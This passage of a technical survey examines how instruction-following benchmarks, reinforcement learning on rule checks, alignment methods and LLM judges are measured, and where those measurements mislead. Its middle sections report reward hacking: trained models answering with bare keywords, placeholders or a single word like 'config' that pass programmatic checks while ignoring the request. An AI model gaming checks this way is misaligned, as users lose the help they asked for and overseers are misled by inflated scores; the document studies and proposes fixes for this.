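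One IFEval prompt asks what happened while China's Tang dynasty was in power, and requires the word "war" at least 8 times and "peace" at least 10 times. An answer containing only "war" eight times and "peace" ten times would meet both word requirements, while an accurate account of the dynasty's founding, expansion, rebellions and fall would miss one if it used "peace" only nine times.

| Invented answer | "war" | "peace" | Constraints met | Prompt passed |
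|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two words repeated | 8 | 10 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Accurate history | 8 | 9 | 1 of 2 | No |

Loose scoring gives the same result, because deleting lines or asterisks can't add a word. This weakness matters little while responses address the question anyway, but a great deal once training rewards only passing the checks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. One constraint requires at least ten palindromes, and another requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, but Olmo 3.1 has since scored above 50%.

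Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap between scores on the two benchmarks doesn't establish overfitting by itself. Including ten palindromes in a response, for example, would be hard even for a model that was never tuned for IFEval.

One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on the same kinds of constraint that IFEval uses but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better. Models therefore partly learn particular versions of a constraint, and do so less when their training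 is more varied.

### Training on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model's score with the result of a program's check. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea when they used unit tests as a reward for PPO.

"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" describes training a model on ordinary prompts with up to six added constraints. These constraints come from the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, programs check whether each answer meets the constraints, and GRPO uses the results as rewards. After this training, IFEval tests the model on types of constraints it has trained on, while IFBench tests it on types it hasn't.

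| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The base models have no scores from before training because they had no chat format. All three tuned models improved by more points on IFBench than on IFEval, so the training helped with unfamiliar constraints too. The base models finished higher on IFBench than their tuned counterparts, possibly because they had also learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

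In a separate experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with another that broke at least one.

| Strict score after training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the SFT model | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| GRPO, starting from the SFT model | 85.8 | 28.6 |
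| DPO, starting from the DPO model | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| GRPO, starting from the DPO model | 89.7 | 30.6 |

The SFT model started at 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues label only the later scores as strict, so the gains may be slightly larger than they look.

GRPO beats DPO by 9 or 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 points on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the results don't show that GRPO is better on unfamiliar constraints. An evaluation that used only IFEval would have found a large advantage for reinforcement learning.

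The DPO data was also limited because the five models rarely met every constraint on a hard prompt. More than half of the fully correct answers were to prompts with only one constraint, and 2% were to prompts with five. GRPO, however, could learn from partial success on the harder prompts.

### Judged win rates for the same models

Pyatkin and colleagues also report scores on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K.

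| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO version after training on the checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base, after training on the checks | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

DPO raised both the rule scores and the judge's score. Training the DPO model on the rule checks raised its rule scores further but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 12.2 points, far more than sampling error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the retrained version would win about 35% of direct comparisons with the original DPO model.

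Obeying difficult constraints can make an answer worse, but most AlpacaEval prompts contain none. The lower score therefore suggests that the training changed how the model answers ordinary requests. The Qwen model is an extreme case. It has the highest IFBench score in the table and an AlpacaEval score close to zero, though nobody had tuned it for chat or mathematics.

### Answers that pass the checks and miss the request

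Pyatkin and colleagues published an example similar to the invented Tang answer. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and adds constraints on length, keywords and highlighted text. The model's answer repeats "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold and never attempts the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a weakness in the check instead of doing the task.

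Some constraints are also easier to satisfy in a short answer, so a model can raise its reward by writing less. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others. An answer of $n$ words then passes with probability $0.99^n$, which is about 90% for ten words and 5% for 300.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) detects such answers by scoring each answer separately on the constraints and on the request. Programs check the constraints, and a judge that doesn't see them rates the answer from 1 to 10 as a reply to the request.

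Leading models answered IFBench prompts with and without the constraints, and each answer's quality rating was the average of ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that met more constraints tended to have lower quality ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request received 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but received a rating of 2.

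Constraints can lower an answer's rating without any reward hacking. A summary in which every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly even from a capable model. Comparing answers to the same constrained prompts before and after training avoids this problem. Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models on the checks alone. Quality ratings, now from GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell by an average of 1.26 points where the answer passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where training turned a failing answer into a passing one.

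In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a Python function without any word appearing more than five times. The original model's answer passed the check and earned a 7, so it was possible to satisfy the constraint and still explain the function. After training on the checks, the model answered only "config", which also passed but earned a 1.

These averages don't show how often reward hacking occurs. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures it directly with trap prompts. One prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the test checks whether the model returns the placeholder "<<title>>" instead of writing a title. Other checks detect dummy lists, repeated characters and copied section markers. Models never train on the traps, so they can't learn to avoid them.

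When only programs checked the responses, the hack rate on these prompts reached 65.7% during training. The rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower, because Guo and colleagues designed the traps to invite shortcuts. But the test misses any shortcut that doesn't match its patterns.

### Adding the request back into the reward

Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by having a judge decide whether the answer does what the user wanted. The model earns the reward only if its answer passes this "intent check" and the other checks. They report that the intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A version trained without it scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.4% for their best model trained with it, but had a high hack rate. Choosing between these two models by IFEval alone would therefore favor the one with the higher hack rate.

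Yoon and colleagues' correction, called CALIF, needs no judge during training. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The checks approximate the first factor, whether the answer meets the constraints, but ignore the second, how natural the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. CALIF estimates this naturalness with $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the answer when it sees only the request. For a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original model gave a full answer with an $\ell$ of −1.25. After training on the checks, the model wrote two sentences with an $\ell$ of −5.05, one of which was "Every sentence ends with an emoji."

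Rewarding a high $\ell$ directly caused a new kind of hacking, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The smallest model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets two limits. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the values of $\ell$ for these answers are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. With $r$ for the share of constraints that the new answer meets, the reward is usually

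$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer that meets no constraints earns nothing. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | Before training | Checks only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, loose score | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Judged quality, 1 to 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
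| Quality change, failing to passing | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Quality change, passing both times | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |

CALIF keeps about 43% of the gain in constraints met and avoids the average loss of quality. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared answers directly, CALIF had a 78.1% win rate against training on the checks alone. Some of that lead may come from the judge's preference for longer answers. For the smallest model, answers averaged 550 tokens with CALIF and 152 with the checks alone. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is unclear how large the improvement would seem to people.

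A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. For the smallest model, training with a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the IFBench score by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.6 for CALIF.

Pyatkin and colleagues had tried a different correction, adding a bonus for a high reward-model score and a penalty for a low one whenever an answer met some of the constraints. Applied to the Tülu 3 DPO model, this method scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. CALIF reached 29.8 on IFBench from the same starting model. Both IFBench scores are far below the 44.6 that Pyatkin and colleagues reached with the checks alone, which suggests that the model gained much of that score by giving worse answers. The training runs differed in length and settings, so the comparison is only rough.

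### Code checks, judges and their combination

Programs can't check every constraint that users set. For *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) divided constraints into hard ones, such as length, format and keywords, and soft ones, such as style and content. They tested ways of checking both on a benchmark also called IFBench, unrelated to the one by Pyatkin and colleagues. Each instruction in it comes with two answers, and the judge must pick the one that follows the instruction better. Unlike Qwen 2.5 72B, the judge QwQ-32B writes out its reasoning before deciding.

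| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B judge only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| QwQ judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, QwQ judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some figures are below 50%, presumably because giving both answers the same verdict counts as a mistake. The QwQ judge did especially badly on keywords and length, which require counting. Code did badly on soft constraints, as expected. Combining the two is about as accurate as using the better method for each type, but it still picks the wrong answer or fails to choose in about 42% of cases.

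Peng and colleagues then used these methods as rewards to train the Tülu 3 SFT model. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code, hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge, soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
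| Judge, all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

The combined reward did best on IFEval and Multi-IF. With the code-only reward, the model improved on IFEval but fell below its starting score on CFBench. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so the code-only reward did not score most of them. IFEval tests only constraints that code can check, but training on soft constraints alone still raised the IFEval score by 7.8 points, so some of the skill carries over from soft constraints to these.

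The combined reward also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, while Pyatkin and colleagues' training on code checks lowered their model's score. Including a judge in the reward may have preserved answer quality, but the starting models also differed. Peng and colleagues started from an SFT model at 7.9, which had more room to improve than Pyatkin and colleagues' DPO model at 33.5. When Peng and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model with the combined reward, its score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

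### What the score can show after training

If a model trained on IFEval's constraints scores well on IFEval, the score shows that the training worked. A high score on IFBench is stronger evidence that the model can follow instructions, because IFBench tests it on unfamiliar constraints. But new constraints don't rule out reward hacking. One model answered an IFBench prompt with "Config", and an answer that short can satisfy many rules the model has never seen.

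A rule score is therefore an upper limit on how often the model does everything the user asked. If a model passes the checks on 27% of prompts and answers the request in 80% of those cases, it fully succeeds on about 22% of prompts. If training then raises the pass rate to 45% but only 40% of the passing answers address the request, full success falls to 18% even though the rule score rises by 18 points. The 80% and 40% figures are invented, and the published averages don't show the real ones.

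AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written criteria for both the request and the constraints, comes closer to measuring full success. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, training on the checks alone barely changed the share of Tülu 3 answers that met every criterion, from 27.7% to 28.4%, and lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's share from 18.1% to 12.4%. CALIF raised the shares to 32.9% for Tülu 3 and 19.3% for the Qwen3 model.

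## Six tuning methods compared on separate qualities

Yoon and colleagues rated how well each answer met the request separately from whether it met the constraints, which let them see that training on rule checks made answers worse. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) divided quality further, into factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity. They also measured diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They compared six tuning methods on LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, so the rankings may not apply to current models.

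### Methods and instruments

Besides SFT, PPO, DPO and best-of-N sampling (here the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, chosen by a reward model), the comparison includes two other methods:

- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reference model.

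The SFT model learned only from ordinary instructions. The other methods also used safety preferences, either directly or through the reward model. SFT's poor safety results may therefore come from its data rather than from imitation as a method.

| Quality | Prompts | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Ordinary requests | Judge |
| Factuality of summaries | Reddit posts | Factual-consistency classifier |
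| Conciseness | Ordinary requests, Reddit posts | Judge |
| Safety | Harmful and ordinary requests | Judge |
| Proactivity | Harmful requests | Judge |
| Diversity | Ordinary requests, Reddit posts | Three automatic measures |

The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each answer as better than, equal to or worse than a reference answer on every quality in a single reply. Proactivity means a refusal also explains the danger or suggests a safe alternative.

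### Results by method

The tables give results at a sampling temperature of 1. "Familiar" prompts resemble the training data, while the other test sets are new to the models. Factuality and conciseness scores are the share of answers that the judge rated at least as good as the reference. Janiak and colleagues calculated confidence intervals but published only the range of their widths, so the margins here are based on the number of prompts in each set.

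| | Factuality, familiar | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, multi-step | Conciseness, familiar | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 61.2% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6% | 62.6% | 82.9% | 50.6% | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 62.1% | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
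| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 40.1% | 31.9% | 37.9% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 61.9% | 44.1% | 52.9% |
| Largest 95% margin | ±2.7 | ±3.4 | ±3.7 | ±3.0 | ±3.5 | ±4.2 |

On new prompts, DPO and KTO scored 7 to 10 points higher than PPO for factuality, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. PPO scored slightly lower than SFT on both sets of prompts, but the two methods are too close to separate, although Janiak and colleagues describe SFT as the weakest on new prompts.

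PPO was much more concise than DPO and KTO. This advantage is less certain at a temperature of 0.1, where PPO's conciseness on familiar prompts is 64% in one of the paper's tables and 31% in another.

| | Harmful requests answered, familiar | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Proactivity, familiar | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 53.9% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
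| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 75.0% | 20.2% | 4.2% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 67.2% | 46.1% | 32.8% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 94.0% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 86.3% | 36.8% | 23.5% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 72.8% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Largest 95% margin | ±1.6 | ±3.7 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 |

The proactivity margins do not include an adjustment for how often each model refused. DPO and PPO were clearly the safest on new harmful requests. KTO looked almost as safe as they did on familiar ones, so testing only on those would have hidden the large gap between KTO and the other two on new requests.

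Janiak and colleagues also average three safety measures into one misleading score: the share of harmful requests refused, a broader harmlessness rating, and the share of harmless requests answered. The SFT model answered 91% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests but scored 38.8% overall because it almost never refused a harmless one. A model that never refused anything could score 33%.

DPO's long answers help explain why it did best on proactivity and badly on conciseness. A single win rate would merge these effects according to how much weight the judge gave each. The contrast between the two scores also suggests that the judge wasn't just repeating one general impression, even though it rated all the qualities together.

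The safety ranking differed on a second base model, Qwen2, where DPO answered 42.4% of BeaverTails' harmful requests and KTO answered 16.9%, the reverse of their order on LLaMA. That test did not include PPO.

Janiak and colleagues measure generalization by subtracting a model's score on new prompts from its score on familiar ones. But each set of prompts has its own reference answers, and a score can fall just because the references are better. The judge model itself drafted the references for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, and people then corrected them. DataAdvisor's are especially detailed and proactive. Comparing methods within one test set avoids this problem because every method is scored against the same references.

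### Ties and agreement with people

Counting a tie as a full success changes what the score means. If $W$ is the share of wins and $T$ the share of ties, the win–tie rate is

$$W + T = \left(W + \tfrac{T}{2}\right) + \tfrac{T}{2}$$

The part in parentheses is the ordinary win rate, so the win–tie rate adds half a point to it for every point of ties. Suppose method A wins 30% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30%, while method B wins 45%, ties 15% and loses 40%. A leads 70% to 60% on the win–tie rate, but B leads 52.5% to 50% on the ordinary one. The win–tie rate suits safety, where matching a good refusal is enough. It is less suitable for finding which method improves on the reference, because it counts a tie the same as a win.

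To check the judge, three annotators rated answers to 160 prompts as a success (a win or tie) or a loss. They agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The safety figure covers only agreement on whether the answer to a harmful request was harmful.

Raw agreement is easy to achieve when nearly every answer deserves the same label. If people call a share $p$ of answers successes and the judge calls a share $q$ successes, two sets of independent labels would agree at a rate of

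$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the judge and people each call 98% of answers safe, they would agree 96% of the time by chance, compared with 52% if each calls 60% safe. When people call 98% of answers safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 98% of the time without detecting any harmful ones. Janiak and colleagues do not publish these shares, so the 98.4% agreement could reflect the judge's ability to detect harmful answers or the answers being mostly safe. Chance-corrected measures of agreement address this problem.

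The annotators also rated answers from the wrong models for this purpose: Command R+, Mistral NeMo, Mixtral 8x7B and the judge model itself, rather than the tuned LLaMA models. These strong chat models probably gave few harmful answers, while the SFT model gave many.

Low agreement between judges supports the concern about conciseness. When Janiak and colleagues compared the judges Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in pairs, they agreed 97% to 100% of the time on safety, 61% to 84% on factuality and 35% to 65% on conciseness. DPO's and KTO's large deficits in conciseness are probably real, but a difference of a few points could depend on the judge.

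One worked example in the judge's instructions is also faulty. It rates an answer as better on factuality for claiming that the word "dish" comes from "grass". The example was probably translated from Polish, where the two words are similar, but the claim is false in English.

### Classifiers for factual consistency and toxicity

Janiak and colleagues scored the factuality of Reddit summaries with HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier that checks for claims the post doesn't support. Best-of-16 scored highest, at 88.3%, while PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored about 81%. But the judge rated best-of-16 summaries at least as concise as the reference on only 12% of posts, compared with about 53% for every other method.

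The reward model may have selected long summaries that repeated much of the post. Copied sentences are supported by the source, so a consistency classifier can rate them highly even though a summary should condense the post. The classifier can also pass an accurate summary that omits the main point, such as "The landlord owns the fridge" when the post is about the fridge being broken. Janiak and colleagues did not compare the classifier with human ratings, so its error rate on these summaries is unknown.

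A classifier for harmful content has a similar limitation. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) defined safety as the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier did not flag. On prompts about cybercrime, a base OLMo 3 7B model scored 35.9%, which rose to 99.8% after KTO with a larger model's answers as the desirable examples. The tuned model may be much safer, but the classifier would also leave a stock refusal or an irrelevant reply unflagged. Like Xu and colleagues' safety rates from a cost model, this score should be reported with a measure of helpfulness.

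Classifier errors matter most when they affect some methods more than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of detailed safety advice but never flags a short refusal. A model that gives only such advice would score 90%, and one that always refuses would score 100%, although neither gives a harmful answer. An error rate measured on ordinary web text would not reveal this bias.

### Three measures of diversity

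Janiak and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured their diversity in three ways. The first measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers, so 16 identical answers score 0.

The second uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The original version is

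$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{entail}} - p_{\text{contradict}}\big]$$

averaged over pairs of sentences from different answers. It runs from 0 to 2, and a value above 1 means more contradiction than entailment. Janiak and colleagues used only the entailment probability and weighted it by how similar the answers were.

The third counts distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ words). Longer texts repeat more of them, so a simple ratio of distinct to total n-grams would penalize length. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) instead divides the number of distinct n-grams, $N$, by the number expected from $C$ random draws out of $V$ possibilities:

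$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

If $V$ is 1,000, then 100 random draws give about 95 distinct items and 1,000 draws give about 632. The simple ratio would fall from 0.95 to 0.63, while EAD stays at 1.

The measures can give different results for the same texts. "My landlord won't repair the fridge" and "The owner refuses to fix our refrigerator" share few words but mean nearly the same thing, so only EAD would score them as diverse. "The landlord fixed the fridge" and "The landlord never fixed the fridge" share most of their words and probably have similar embeddings, but the entailment measure should detect the contradiction.

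Such a disagreement appears in the AlpacaEval results. Higher values mean more diversity on all three measures.

| | Embedding distance | Entailment | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.288 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| PPO | 0.302 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| DPO | 0.261 | 0.757 | 0.782 |
| KTO | 0.195 | 0.769 | 0.805 |
| ORPO | 0.308 | 0.771 | 0.811 |

KTO has by far the lowest diversity of meaning but almost the highest diversity of wording. Averaging the measures hides this difference, which is one reason the methods look similar on the paper's overall diversity score. The paper describes that score as an average of all three measures, but the published values match an average of only embedding distance and EAD. The values for summaries also appear to be inverted. Best-of-16 has no separate diversity measurements.

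Janiak and colleagues say that every preference method except ORPO reduced embedding diversity, but in their figures PPO is slightly more diverse than SFT on both familiar prompts and AlpacaEval.

### Reinforcement learning, generalization and lost diversity

Much of this design comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on summarization and instruction following, again with LLaMA 7B. PPO had higher GPT-4 win rates than SFT on both familiar and new prompts. Its win rate fell much less than SFT's when the new prompts were multi-step instructions, but the two fell by similar amounts on easier changes of task.

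The human check of the summarization results covered only 25 news articles. On these, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summary to the reference 24% of the time and SFT's 8% of the time, while human labelers preferred each 30% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a large lead for PPO, but the human result doesn't confirm the lead in GPT-4's judgments.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT generalized as well as or better than reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks when its training prompts were more varied.

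On summaries, Kirk and colleagues found that PPO greatly reduced diversity among answers to the same post, as measured by embeddings and EAD, but made no meaningful difference on the entailment measure. Diversity across different posts fell less. They also found no meaningful difference in early tests on instruction following, which fits Janiak and colleagues' results for PPO. A stronger KL penalty lowered both diversity and performance on summaries.

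Karouzos and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they adapted models to a new subject using a larger model's answers as the preferred ones. This training greatly reduced the drop in performance on the new subject but made the models' answers much more alike.

A win rate can't detect this loss because it scores one answer at a time. Suppose one model always writes story A, another always writes story B, and each story beats the baseline 70% of the time. A third model that chooses between the stories at random also has a 70% win rate, even though it is the only one with any diversity. For the same reason, no score that meets Zhang and Ranganath's mixture requirement can reward variety.

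Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found an extreme case in Olmo 3 7B. On story writing, both final versions won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, but embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. For the version that reasons before answering, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so someone using only EAD would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

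In some models, most of the diversity loss happened during SFT, before preference tuning. On average across 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity during SFT and 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. The version that answers directly lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages. The reasoning version's SFT data came from only two models, which may explain its early loss.

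Some loss of diversity is desirable, because wrong answers add to diversity and a better model gives fewer of them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers alone. On IFEval, about 83% of the loss remained after they removed the incorrect answers, compared with 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, both programming benchmarks. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which compares definitions of diversity, describes a study of open-ended programming in which preference-tuned models produced more semantic diversity than SFT or base models once quality was taken into account. The main reason was that more of their programs were valid.

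## Checking and correcting the judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped establish language models as judges. In its experiment, 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared six chat models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 judged the same models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

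Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two tuned versions of one model are usually closely matched, so the overall agreement rate probably overstates how well a judge can compare tuning methods.

Zheng and colleagues also measured position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the verdict changed, the judges mostly favored whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise.

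### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance. Without ties there are two possible verdicts, so chance agreement is about 50% and GPT-4's 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties, chance agreement is about a third, and 66% gives 0.49. Between two people, kappa is 0.62 without ties and 0.45 with them.

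In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. They used the human votes from MT-Bench and the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, which have objectively correct verdicts. The table shows seven of the judges. Position bias is the distance between one position's share of wins and 50%.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias (points) |
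|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |

The judges' scores are close together on MT-Bench but vary widely on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Checking a judge against people's preferences, as MT-Bench does, therefore doesn't show whether it can recognize a wrong answer. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have lowered those models' scores.

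On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they quote. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about ties. The judges' kappas are also less alarming than they look, because they are close to the kappa of 0.45 between two people in the 2023 experiment.

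### Repeatable judges that measure badly

Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of the judges several times on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. A repeatable judge can still be biased, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap with absolute scores. Nine people rated 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored each answer three times. The three scores were identical for 97% of answers with Llama and 92% with Qwen, but the correlation with the average human rating was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the raters'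 scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. However, both judges were small, and the answers came from a very weak model.

A judge can be tested without human preferences by giving it pairs in which neither answer is better. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen judges two copies of the same answer for each of 102 prompts. The only correct verdict was a tie, and neither judge ever picked a winner. But when one answer was better according to the dataset's labels, they chose it in only 59% to 87% of cases, depending on the judge and its instructions. A judge could pass the first test by calling every pair a tie, so that test doesn't show whether it can recognize a better answer.

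Answers with different wording but equal merit are harder to judge. In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same items on a checklist. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly called a tie on identical texts, but it picked a winner in every pair in both orders. In 58 pairs, it chose the same position both times. Qwen 2.5 14B chose the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs. Swapping the order can't show whether those 27 choices are errors, and some may not be, since people might also prefer one wording.

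Stricter instructions stopped Qwen 2.5 32B from picking winners among the equivalent answers. But they also led it to declare ties in many pairs that had the smallest real difference, so its success at recognizing that difference fell from 94% to 50%.

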